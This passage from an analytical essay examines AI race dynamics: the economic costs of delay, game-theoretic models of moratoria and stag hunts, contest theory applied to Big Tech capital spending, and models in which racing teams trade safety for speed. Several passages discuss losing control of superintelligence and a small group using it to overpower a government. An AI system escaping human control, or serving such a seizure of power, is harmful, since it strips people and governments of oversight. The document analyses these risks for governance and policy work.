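The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, has a related fear that a handful of frontier developers will come to dominate AI. In *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he opposes restrictions on open models, which he considers critical for security, innovation and competition. His firm invests in start-ups that would benefit from such models. His position is hard to combine with Aschenbrenner's, because protecting the lead requires some of the restrictions that critics of regulatory capture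 most dislike. An American company that publishes its best model gives it to Chinese developers too, and Sacks's objection to licensing chip sales abroad conflicts with the export controls that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic count on.

### The cost of delay

People who argue that slowing AI would delay large benefits have to show how large the benefits are, how much later they would arrive, and how little the delay would improve safety. The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to raise annual economic growth from about 2% to about 2.5%, and no further because of human bottlenecks, according to *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), a summary of one of his talks. On that estimate, a one-year delay would leave output about 0.5% lower in every later year. If a catastrophe would end all future output, the delay would be worth its economic cost as long as it cut the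 chance of catastrophe by more than about half a percentage point.

A delay could also lead to deaths, which growth figures don't count. Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.7% of everyone alive. Even on the extreme assumption that a year's delay caused all those deaths, it would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. On that assumption, someone who puts the total risk of extinction below 0.7% should oppose even a year's delay. Sacks seems close to this view. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". For someone who accepts anything like the AI Futures Project's figures,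 the harm from a year's delay is small compared with the risk.

Cowen calls AI "plan A" for stabilising public debt, so a slowdown could also make a fiscal crisis more likely. But Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, notes that the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. The a16z Show's historical case against regulation is weak. By its own figures, productivity growth was three times today's rate in 1880 and twice in 1930, so half of the fall came before the regulations it blames.

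Cowen also doubts that a slowdown is possible. Asked in The Free Press what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much," arguing that even if some AI companies went bankrupt, the foundation for building models would remain and keep growing. If he is right, a limit on speed would add little safety and delay the benefits only slightly.

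## The case that racing is against the racers' own interest

Several writers reject the assumption, behind the argument for keeping the lead, that winning is worth the risks of racing. They think a government that understood the payoffs would hold back out of self-interest alone, and that governments race because they overestimate the benefits of winning or underestimate the danger. If they are right, an agreement needs less enforcement than its critics suppose, because each party would want to keep it as long as the others did.

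### A race without a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) question what a country could win. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but countries competing in AI will keep gaining capabilities with no fixed end point. They argue that a country could make a temporary lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They want politicians who mean any of these things by "winning" to say so.

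Another argument against racing is that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up helps its rivals speed up too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company kept its methods quiet, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. AI products also lack strong network effects, which would protect the first company to market by making its product more useful as more people joined.

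Some military and industrial leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines. Arbel and Tokson reply that those leads rest on factories and know-how that are hard to copy, whereas AI advances spread through papers, public access to models and staff who change jobs. Their argument applies only partly to frontier AI, which also needs scarce chips and huge data centres.

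Recursive self-improvement is a more serious exception, because it could make a lead of a few months grow instead of eroding. Writing in May 2026, Arbel and Tokson expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. Amodei later reported that self-improvement had drastically sped up progress. His report makes the exception harder to dismiss, but it doesn't settle whether a lead would grow, since a rival that reaches the same stage a few months later speeds up too.

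### Why a decisive prize would also be dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument what Arbel and Tokson deny: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. The paper argues that anyone who believes this should be afraid to race.

The first danger is war. As Aschenbrenner acknowledges, China would have an incentive to attack an American project before it finished. The United States could avoid an attack if China failed to see what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but hiding a project that large would be very hard. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Without good security, Chinese spies could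 steal the research and erase the American lead. But good security would give China more reason to attack, so the long, well-guarded lead that Aschenbrenner wants is also the kind most likely to provoke a war.

A decisive advantage also requires AI to improve so fast that no rival can respond in time, which would leave people just as little time to keep the system under control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of a system that could defeat any foreign army could also overpower their own government, so the United States might lose its democracy even after winning the race.

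The argument about war is the least certain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, though they think it more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The two cases against racing also don't address someone who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage, such as better drones and faster growth. That person can think the advantage worth having without expecting it to provoke an attack. Arbel and Tokson themselves call an American lead worth having, but they object to treating it as a reason to skip the usual weighing of costs and benefits.

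*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion by considering only the risk of losing control. The essay responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. The essay replies that restraint needs no threat of retaliation if building alone is already a bad bet. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the essay's threshold is a 10% chance of doom, and both Amodei and Musk have put the chance at 10% or more.

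### When a moratorium serves both sides

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the prize and the danger together. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025.

In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where second place is as good as first, to 1, where the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −*C*.

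The frontrunner's advantage, Δ, is an index that combines computing power, research progress and wealth. When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. This logistic curve gives 50% when the states are level and approaches 100% as the lead grows. The term σ stands for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, even a slight lead nearly decides the race.

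Each state also has a safety level, *s*, which is the chance that it avoids catastrophe if it wins. Pausing gives *s* = 1, and racing gives *s* = 0.85, a 15% risk. Skimping on safety makes a state faster, by as much as if its capability had risen by 1 − *s*, or 0.15. Against a rival that pauses, racing therefore raises a state's chance of winning from *P* to

*R* = *P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*) exp(−*B*)), with *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

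Racing alone gains a state (*R* − *P*)*W* on average. It costs *R*(1 − *s*)(1 + *C*), because a racer that wins but loses control forfeits the prize of 1 and suffers *C* as well. A moratorium is an equilibrium when, for both states,

*R*(1 − *s*)(1 + *C*) ≥ (*R* − *P*)*W*.

In the paper's first example, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. If the states are level, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, which adds 0.32 to its expected payoff. It also creates a 12% chance of catastrophe, which lowers that payoff by about 0.12 × (1 + *C*). The moratorium is an equilibrium once *C* reaches 1.59, so catastrophe has to be only about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

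A state whose rival races anyway faces a much worse choice. Pausing would cut its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, and would lower the overall risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%. It should pause in that case only if *C* is at least 8.86. Between the two values the game is a stag hunt. The paper also maps two other settings, which give these values for level states:

| Setting | Moratorium is an equilibrium from | Pausing is best whatever the rival does from |
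|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* = 1.59 | *C* = 8.86 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 (more uncertainty) | *C* = 0.76 | *C* = 2.16 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 (smaller advantage) | *C* = 0.81 | *C* = 5.91 |

A lead makes the moratorium harder to sustain, because the state that is behind has more to gain by racing. Suppose *W* is 1, σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner leads by 0.2, slightly more than racing adds. The frontrunner would pause even against a racing rival once *C* passed 1.35, but the laggard would keep racing against a paused frontrunner until *C* reached 3.56. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once the United States is clearly winning. His offer to share the benefits would help, because it amounts to lowering *W*. If *W* were 0.7, the laggard would stop racing when *C* reached 2.19.

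The model favors a moratorium in one respect, because it assumes that a pause removes all danger and that somebody still builds superintelligence afterward and wins. If a 5% risk remained after a pause, and racing gave the same boost in speed, the threshold for level states in the first example would rise from 1.59 to 2.69.

### Where the argument weakens

Whether a moratorium holds depends heavily on how dangerous a government thinks racing is. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, but they note that median forecasts of human extinction are often nearer 5%. In the model, a lower risk also means a smaller gain in speed, but a government may well believe that racing is both fast and fairly safe. If racing still raised the chance of winning from 50% to 82% while carrying a 5%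 risk, *C* would have to reach 6.8 before a moratorium held. At a 1% risk, it would have to reach 38.

Some leaders appear to hold such a view. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He may be wrong about the risks, but racing is sensible given what he believes. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, and cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence predates the current US administration, which, according to Rendall and colleagues, has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

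A government may also fear defeat as much as catastrophe. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. Because it regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, it takes the smaller risk and builds. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

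*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the fear of coming second, however great, cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side builds, nobody comes second, so the loss from coming second does not affect whether a country should build when its rival is holding back. (It does in Roussel and colleagues' model, because somebody wins there even after a moratorium.) The fear does change how much a country has to trust its rival before holding back. Suppose the chance of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If coming second is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If coming second is as bad as doom, it needs to be 80% sure.

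Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that danger stops affecting the decision to deploy once a race is under way. Each side expects the other to deploy its system soon, and a catastrophe would hit both whoever caused it, so waiting offers no protection. Because a country would suffer the same harm from a catastrophe whether it deployed first or second, that harm cancels out when it compares the two options. Countries may therefore deploy even when they expect to be worse off for it. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", which grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

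Like RAND's model, Tan's argument depends on the assumption that one side's restraint does not reduce the total risk. Roussel and colleagues assume that restraint reduces it slightly, because a careful state still has some chance of winning, so in their model a high enough *C* makes pausing worthwhile even against a racing rival. Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. Sharing the winner's gains, one of Tan's proposed remedies, would weaken that assumption.

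### What each side thinks the other believes

In a stag hunt, each country has to predict what the other will do.

How sure a country must be that its rival will hold back depends on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Holding back is then the better bet if the country thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore say that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. RAND's stag hunt has payoffs of 6, 5, 3 and 1 for the same outcomes, which raises the threshold to two in three.

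Suppose the United States and China are playing the RAND version and both see the danger, but the United States thinks there is only a 60% chance that China sees it. The United States also knows that China would speed up if it didn't see the danger. Even if the United States were certain that a worried China would hold back, it would be only 60% sure of Chinese restraint, so it speeds up.

Now suppose the United States is 90% sure that China is worried, but believes China is only 60% sure that the United States is. It then expects even a worried China to speed up, for the reason just given, so it speeds up as well. Both governments race even though they see the danger and would rather hold back together. Preventing this may take more than private reassurance. It may take the kind of common knowledge that John Schulman said the July statement helps establish. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg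 and Koh (2026) likewise find that two firms race until disaster when they have too little trust in each other's rationality.

The existing models mostly omit this problem. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same risks and rewards, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for future work.

Talk of a race can destroy the confidence that restraint requires. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, which responds by investing more. Judging by what China says and does in public, Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is now racing to superintelligence, but they think it might start if it became convinced that the United States was racing. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, while Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than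 $53 billion of investment. An American official who wanted to hold back would have to decide which of these better predicts what the Chinese government will do, and Chinese officials have to decide whether Hegseth or Amodei better predicts what the American government will do.

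## Does rivalry explain the rise in spending?

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft spent $154 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023 and expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. People who want a common limit on the speed of AI development tend to see this spending as evidence of a race that no company can leave. The companies mostly say that their customers want more computing than the companies can supply. If they are spending mainly to keep up with each other, a common limit would save them money. But it would cost them sales if customers are waiting, which would give them more reason to fight or evade the limit.

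### What the companies spend

Capital spending is money spent on assets that last for years, here mostly data centres and the chips inside them. *The $700 billion AI bill* puts the four companies' total at $251 billion in 2024 and $412 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked how their forecasts for 2026 rose during the year (in billions of dollars):

| | Forecast in January | Forecast in October | Spent in July–September |
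|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 | 45.2 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 | 210 |

*Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same range, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports the same forecasts for Amazon and Microsoft. The third-quarter total was 84% higher than a year earlier. Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, unless there is "some serious 'pacing'" of the AI market.

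The companies have promised much more than they have spent. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reports that Alphabet's third-quarter filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, $130.5 billion of leases that have not yet started, and $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Such commitments exceed $3 trillion across the four companies and Oracle, with about $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in purchases, according to 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg count. The count is rough because some contracts run for decades and the totals include items such as content licences and consumer hardware.

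Companies can leave some of these contracts more easily than others. Meta's lease on Hyperion, a giant data centre in Louisiana, initially covers only four years from 2029. But Meta has promised to make up bondholders' losses if it does not stay for the full 20 years, according to 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. A company that agreed to slow down would still owe money under deals like this.

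Specialised AI developers also spend heavily, mostly by renting. OpenAI has a contract with Oracle reportedly worth about $300 billion over five years, or $60 billion a year. It also leads Stargate, a largely debt-financed project to invest $500 billion in data centres, according to R&D World. Elon Musk plans to install a million H100s and similar chips at his Colossus site. R&D World gives the price of an H100 as $25,000 to $40,000. At that price, the chips alone would cost $25–40 billion. Adding these sums to the cloud companies' capital spending would count many of the same chips twice, because a developer's rent pays for equipment that a cloud company has bought.

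### A raffle for a prize

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock described a contest that works like a raffle. Each of *n* firms buys as many tickets as it likes, one ticket wins a prize worth *V*, and nobody gets their money back. If a firm spends *x* and its rivals together spend *Y*, its chance of winning is *x*/(*x* + *Y*), so on average it gains

*Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

An extra dollar raises its expected winnings by *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² dollars, and the firm goes on spending until this falls to one. If all the firms are alike, *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*, and each spends

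*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

With a prize of 100:

| Firms | Each spends | All spend together | Each gains on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 75 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |

Rent dissipation, the share of the prize that the contestants together spend, rises with the number of firms. But each firm spends less, because an extra dollar adds less to its chances of winning when its rivals spend more in total. New competitors therefore can't explain why Alphabet's spending rose from $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion a year later.

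The obvious explanation is a larger prize. In Tullock's formula, spending is proportional to the prize, *V*, so the prize would have to be nearly five times as large to explain the four companies' near-fivefold increase in spending since 2023. A smaller increase in the prize could be enough if each further step costs more than the last. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) models a contest in which costs rise with the square of effort and doubling the prize quadruples spending. In that model, a prize 2.2 times as large would be enough.

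The contest could also have become more decisive, with the bigger spender more likely to win. In Tullock's raffle, a firm that outspends its only rival two to one still loses a third of the time. If we raise each firm's spending to a power *r* before calculating the shares, and set *r* = 2, the same firm loses only a fifth of the time. Each firm's equilibrium spending becomes *rV*(*n* − 1)/*n*², so two firms competing for a prize of 100 spend 25 each when *r* is 1 and 37.5 each when it is 1.5. The formula stops applying once the firms would together spend more than the prize, because a firm that expects to lose money can stay out. Four firms competing for the same prize reach that limit when *r* is 4/3 and each spends 25, a third more than in the raffle.

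*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the same idea to arrival dates. In its main example, a developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

Finally, the match could have become more even. Suppose the leader values the prize at 100 and the laggard values it at only 50, perhaps because it has fewer customers to sell to. The leader then spends 22.2 and the laggard 11.1, for a total of 33.3. If both value it at 100, they spend 25 each, for a total of 50. But this change also raises the average value of the prize. If the average stayed the same and both valued the prize at 75, they would spend 18.75 each, for a total of 37.5. Evenness therefore accounts for only a quarter of the increase from 33.3 to 50, and evenness alone would reduce the former leader's spending.

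Greater decisiveness and a more even match could explain part of the increase since 2023. For decisiveness alone to explain all of it, the contest would have had to start as almost a pure lottery, with *r* below 0.3. If the companies are in a contest of this kind, most of the increase probably comes from a larger prize. That doesn't settle whether rivalry is the cause, because a growing market makes winning more valuable but also gives a company more customers to serve if it comes second.

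### When the biggest spender always wins

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder is certain to win, and every bidder pays what it bid. If a firm's bid were predictable, a rival could win by spending slightly more or save its money by dropping out, so firms choose their bids at random. With two firms and a prize of 100, each picks an amount between 0 and 100. A bid of 60 then wins 60% of the time, so its expected winnings equal its cost. Each firm spends 50 on average, so their combined spending averages the whole prize, which is why *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) calls this a "full rent dissipation" contest. Half of the time, they spend more than the prize is worth.

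Making the rivals more equal raises spending much more here than in the raffle. If the leader values the prize at 100 and the laggard at 50, the laggard stays out half the time. The leader spends 25 on average and the laggard 12.5, for a total of 37.5, compared with 100 when both value the prize at 100. Spending is therefore highest when the contest is decisive and the rivals are nearly equal.

Economists' models of patent races also consider how soon someone wins. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, a firm that invests more in research has a higher chance of success in each period. As in Tullock's raffle, each firm invests less when it has more rivals, although somebody makes the invention sooner. Each firm still invests more than would be best for society, because it ignores the losses it causes its rivals.

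In 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers modeled the race as a series of stages, so that one firm could be ahead of another. They found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try hardest when they are close. A firm that is far behind has little to gain from one more step, and once it eases off, the leader can too. This discouragement keeps total spending below the value of the prize. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) derives an upper limit on total spending that depends on the smallest number of battles that could end the contest. If equal effort gives equal chances, two players together spend less than 75% of the prize's value in a best-of-three contest and less than 94% in a best-of-seven.

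Public announcements can increase spending. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that when firms move in turn and can see what earlier firms have spent, even a few firms together spend almost as much as the prize is worth. Early movers spend more to discourage later ones. In a raffle for a prize worth 100, three firms moving in turn spend 35.9, 26.3 and 16.7, or 78.9 in total, compared with 66.7 if they move at the same time. Technology companies announce their capital plans every quarter, so the sequential model may describe them better.

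### People spend more than the theory predicts

In laboratory contests of this kind, played for small amounts of real money, participants usually spend more than theory predicts. In a 2013 survey of 30 experiments, the economist Roman Sheremeta found a median excess of 72%. Four players who overspent by that much would each spend about 32 on a prize of 100, or 129 in total, so on average they would lose money.

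Sheremeta considers several explanations for overspending in contests. Some people enjoy winning for its own sake, and in one experiment many paid to win a contest with no prize. Others make mistakes, misjudge their chances or care about doing better than their opponents. Overspending tends to decline with experience, and pairs who could discuss their bids spent less than individuals. A board that reviews a data-centre plan for months might overspend even less. But AI companies compete for a prize that nobody can value precisely, and the company with the most optimistic estimate is likely to spend the most.

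Even if rivalry leads executives to overspend, it would explain a high level of spending better than a rapid rise. It would explain the rise only if executives had become much more competitive since 2023.

### The case for rivalry

Several analysts apply this theory to AI. *The AI investment race* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. In the model, companies invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify, as Rungcharoenkitkul argues investors did with canals, railways and the internet. In *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), Goswami compares the decision to a prisoner's dilemma in which each company invests heavily whatever the others do, because falling behind could destroy it while overinvesting only costs it money.

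Some executives have reasoned similarly. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the risk of underinvesting "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting, as quoted in *AI Capex Arms Race*. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks the main danger is "moving too slowly" rather than wasting a few hundred billion dollars, according to *The $700 billion AI bill*. Neither remark proves that rivalry is driving the spending, because a company with no serious rivals could also worry about building too little if it expected enormous demand.

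Goswami's claim that every major company has made this choice is too strong. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft began investing much more heavily in 2023, but that Apple did not. Apple has enough money to do the same. It may think it has less to gain from leading in AI than the others do, in which case contest theory also predicts that it would spend little. Or it may have fewer customers waiting to rent chips, which would fit the other explanation just as well.

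Rivalry also makes existing models lose value. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that when one developer releases a stronger model, demand for every other developer's models falls, even though those models are as good as before. A developer therefore has to keep investing just to keep its revenue. The paper concludes that the innovation race involves too little investment for society, even though developers take business from one another. That conclusion doesn't settle whether rivalry makes them invest.

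### The case for customer demand

Cloud companies have plenty of evidence that customers want what they are building. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% to $33.2 billion, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Rijo reports that Alphabet also had a backlog of $567.7 billion in contracted revenue it had not yet earned. Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that customers building software on Google's models were using about 22 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier.

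The companies say they could sell even more. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October, as Chittum reported. Executives have a reason to tell investors this, but Google is also renting extra capacity from outside suppliers, even though this reduces its profits (Jander, 2026, *Google Raises Capex, Wall Street Sells*). Futurum's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* reports that Alphabet describes the arrangement as a bridge until its own data centres catch up. A company that built data centres mainly to discourage rivals would have little reason to rent more capacity at a worse margin.

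Higher prices explain part of the increase. Fortune (2026) reported that in April, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said more expensive components accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion the company then planned to invest. Rivalry may contribute to these higher prices, because the companies bid against each other for the same chips.

Whether customers could pay for the construction is partly a matter of arithmetic. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) proposes a simple condition for a year's AI revenue:

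revenue ≥ capital spending/*L* + operating costs + *rK*

Here *L* is the number of years the equipment lasts, *K* is the capital invested and *r* is the yearly return investors require (not the contest exponent).

Alphabet plans to invest $200 billion in 2026. The company says that servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, make up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure. If the same share applies to the whole $200 billion, the rest goes on buildings that last 20 years, and investors require a return of 10% a year, the investment would cost about $45 billion a year: $22 billion in lost value on the equipment, $3.5 billion in lost value on the buildings and $20 billion for the capital. Google Cloud's annualized revenue is about $62 billion higher than it was a year ago, which would leave $17 billion for electricity, staff and other costs.

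So customers could plausibly pay for much of Alphabet's construction, and a company without rivals might still want to do a lot of it. But the estimate favors the demand explanation because it attributes all of the cloud division's growth to AI, and it depends on the equipment lasting. If servers lose their value in three years, the yearly cost rises to $67 billion, which is more than the new revenue even before electricity costs.

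Falling free cash flow is weaker evidence of rivalry than it looks. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. Over the past year it fell 70% at the four companies combined, to $62 billion, by Fitzgerald's count, and Amazon's went from positive $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June. These figures show that the companies are building ahead of their income. They would do so if they feared rivals, but also if they had customers signed up for the next five years. One analyst Gerut quotes described Alphabet's difficulty as "how do we pay for it" rather than "nobody wants it".

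Demand explains Meta's spending less well. Meta has told investors that its AI investments will take longer to pay off than its established business, and that its AI agent, Muse, takes a lot of computing to run. It expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and then profitable once revenue grows. Meta is therefore spending in anticipation of future customers, and Zuckerberg's fear of moving too slowly probably explains more of its budget than present sales do.

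### When the customers are racing too

Rivalry can itself create demand when a cloud company's customer is a frontier developer. If Anthropic rents more chips to stay ahead of OpenAI, Amazon and Google record higher demand and build more data centres. Both companies could truthfully say that they were only serving their customers, but their spending would still depend on the race between developers.

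The cloud companies also finance some of this demand. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how a cloud company invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on that company's computing, so the investment returns as revenue. The Decoder adds that this revenue helps justify the next round of construction. These deals could make demand look stronger and more independent than it is, but by how much is hard to establish. Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns, accounts for $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog, according to Rijo. That is only 3% of the total, though other customers in the backlog may also depend on Google's money. Pichai says that nearly 500 cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year, so demand doesn't come only from a few AI developers.

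### Telling the two apart

Growth in spending and revenue alone cannot show whether rivalry or customer demand explains the spending. Suppose four companies each spend 10 on capacity for customers and 18.8 competing for a prize of 100. If the market and the prize both double, each company spends 20 on capacity for customers and 37.5 on the contest. An outsider would see spending and sales double together, as they would without a contest.

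That the companies raise their budgets at about the same time is also weak evidence that rivalry drives the spending. In Tullock's contest with four equal firms, if three of them together spend a dollar more, the fourth does best by spending about 33 cents less. Simultaneous increases therefore suggest that something affecting all the companies has changed, such as the value of the prize or the number of customers. The exception is a leader far ahead of its only rival, which does best by spending more when the rival does.

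Better evidence would come from changes that affect one cause and not the other:

| What to observe | If rivalry dominates | If customer demand dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud orders fall | Companies keep building | Companies cut their plans |
| New data centres open | Chips go to research and training | Chips go to paying customers |
| The shortage of chips ends | Companies accept idle chips and lower margins | Companies slow construction before margins fall far |
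| AI developers lose funding from their suppliers | Orders fall sharply | Other customers take up most of the capacity |

None of these tests has yet produced a clear result. Alphabet kept its spending plans even though growth at Google's search business slowed from 17% to 12% between the second and third quarters, but the relevant demand is for cloud services, and those orders were still growing. Gerut reports that Google Cloud's profit margin widened to 36.2%, which is consistent with strong demand but also with the early part of a race, before all the new capacity opened.

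Nvidia invests in many of the developers that buy its chips, and a cutback in this financing may soon test whether demand explains the rise in spending. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* suggests that a cutback could force cloud companies and AI developers to postpone or reduce their plans. If orders held up anyway, the demand explanation would look much stronger.

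The most useful evidence for designing a slowdown agreement would be how companies divide their chips between research and serving customers. Customers pay for the computing that serves them, whatever rival developers do. Rivalry probably explains more of the spending on research, because developers compete most directly for a lead when they work on the next model. A cap on research compute would still let companies serve the customers who pay for the data centres, so they would lose less by accepting it than by accepting a limit on construction.

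## What does one developer's restraint achieve?

A developer can move chips from research to serving customers without waiting for a law or an agreement. How much this improves safety depends on how its rivals respond and on where the danger comes from, which models of AI races disagree about. If only the first company to build a very powerful AI can cause a catastrophe, a developer that slows down may just let a less careful one get there first. But if every company near the frontier adds to the danger, each one that slows down reduces it.

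### Trading safety for speed

Most later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

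Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. The follower gets about *s* − Δ if it overtakes and *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the level of enmity, so it overtakes whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*. The leader therefore does best to choose *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader chooses 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were only 0.5, it would choose 0.6 and the chance would be 40%.

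Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and extra enmity can make disaster more likely, and were surprised to find that extra information can too. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, two teams are a third apart on average, so with complete enmity the average risk is 67%. With five teams, the leader is only a sixth ahead of the runner-up on average, and the risk is 83%. But if two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. The risk is lower because teams cut safety most when they know they are nearly level, and these teams can't know that.

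In the model, one developer's restraint can also increase the risk. If the leader with the 0.3 lead makes a binding commitment to a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.3, its rival wins with a safety level just under 0.1, and the risk rises from 70% to 90%. A commitment to 0.6 leaves the risk at 70%, and only a larger one lowers it. If the leader commits to complete safety, the rival can win at 0.7, and the risk falls to 30%. The leader loses the race in all three cases, so with complete enmity it has no reason to make any of these commitments.

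### Racing for something not worth having

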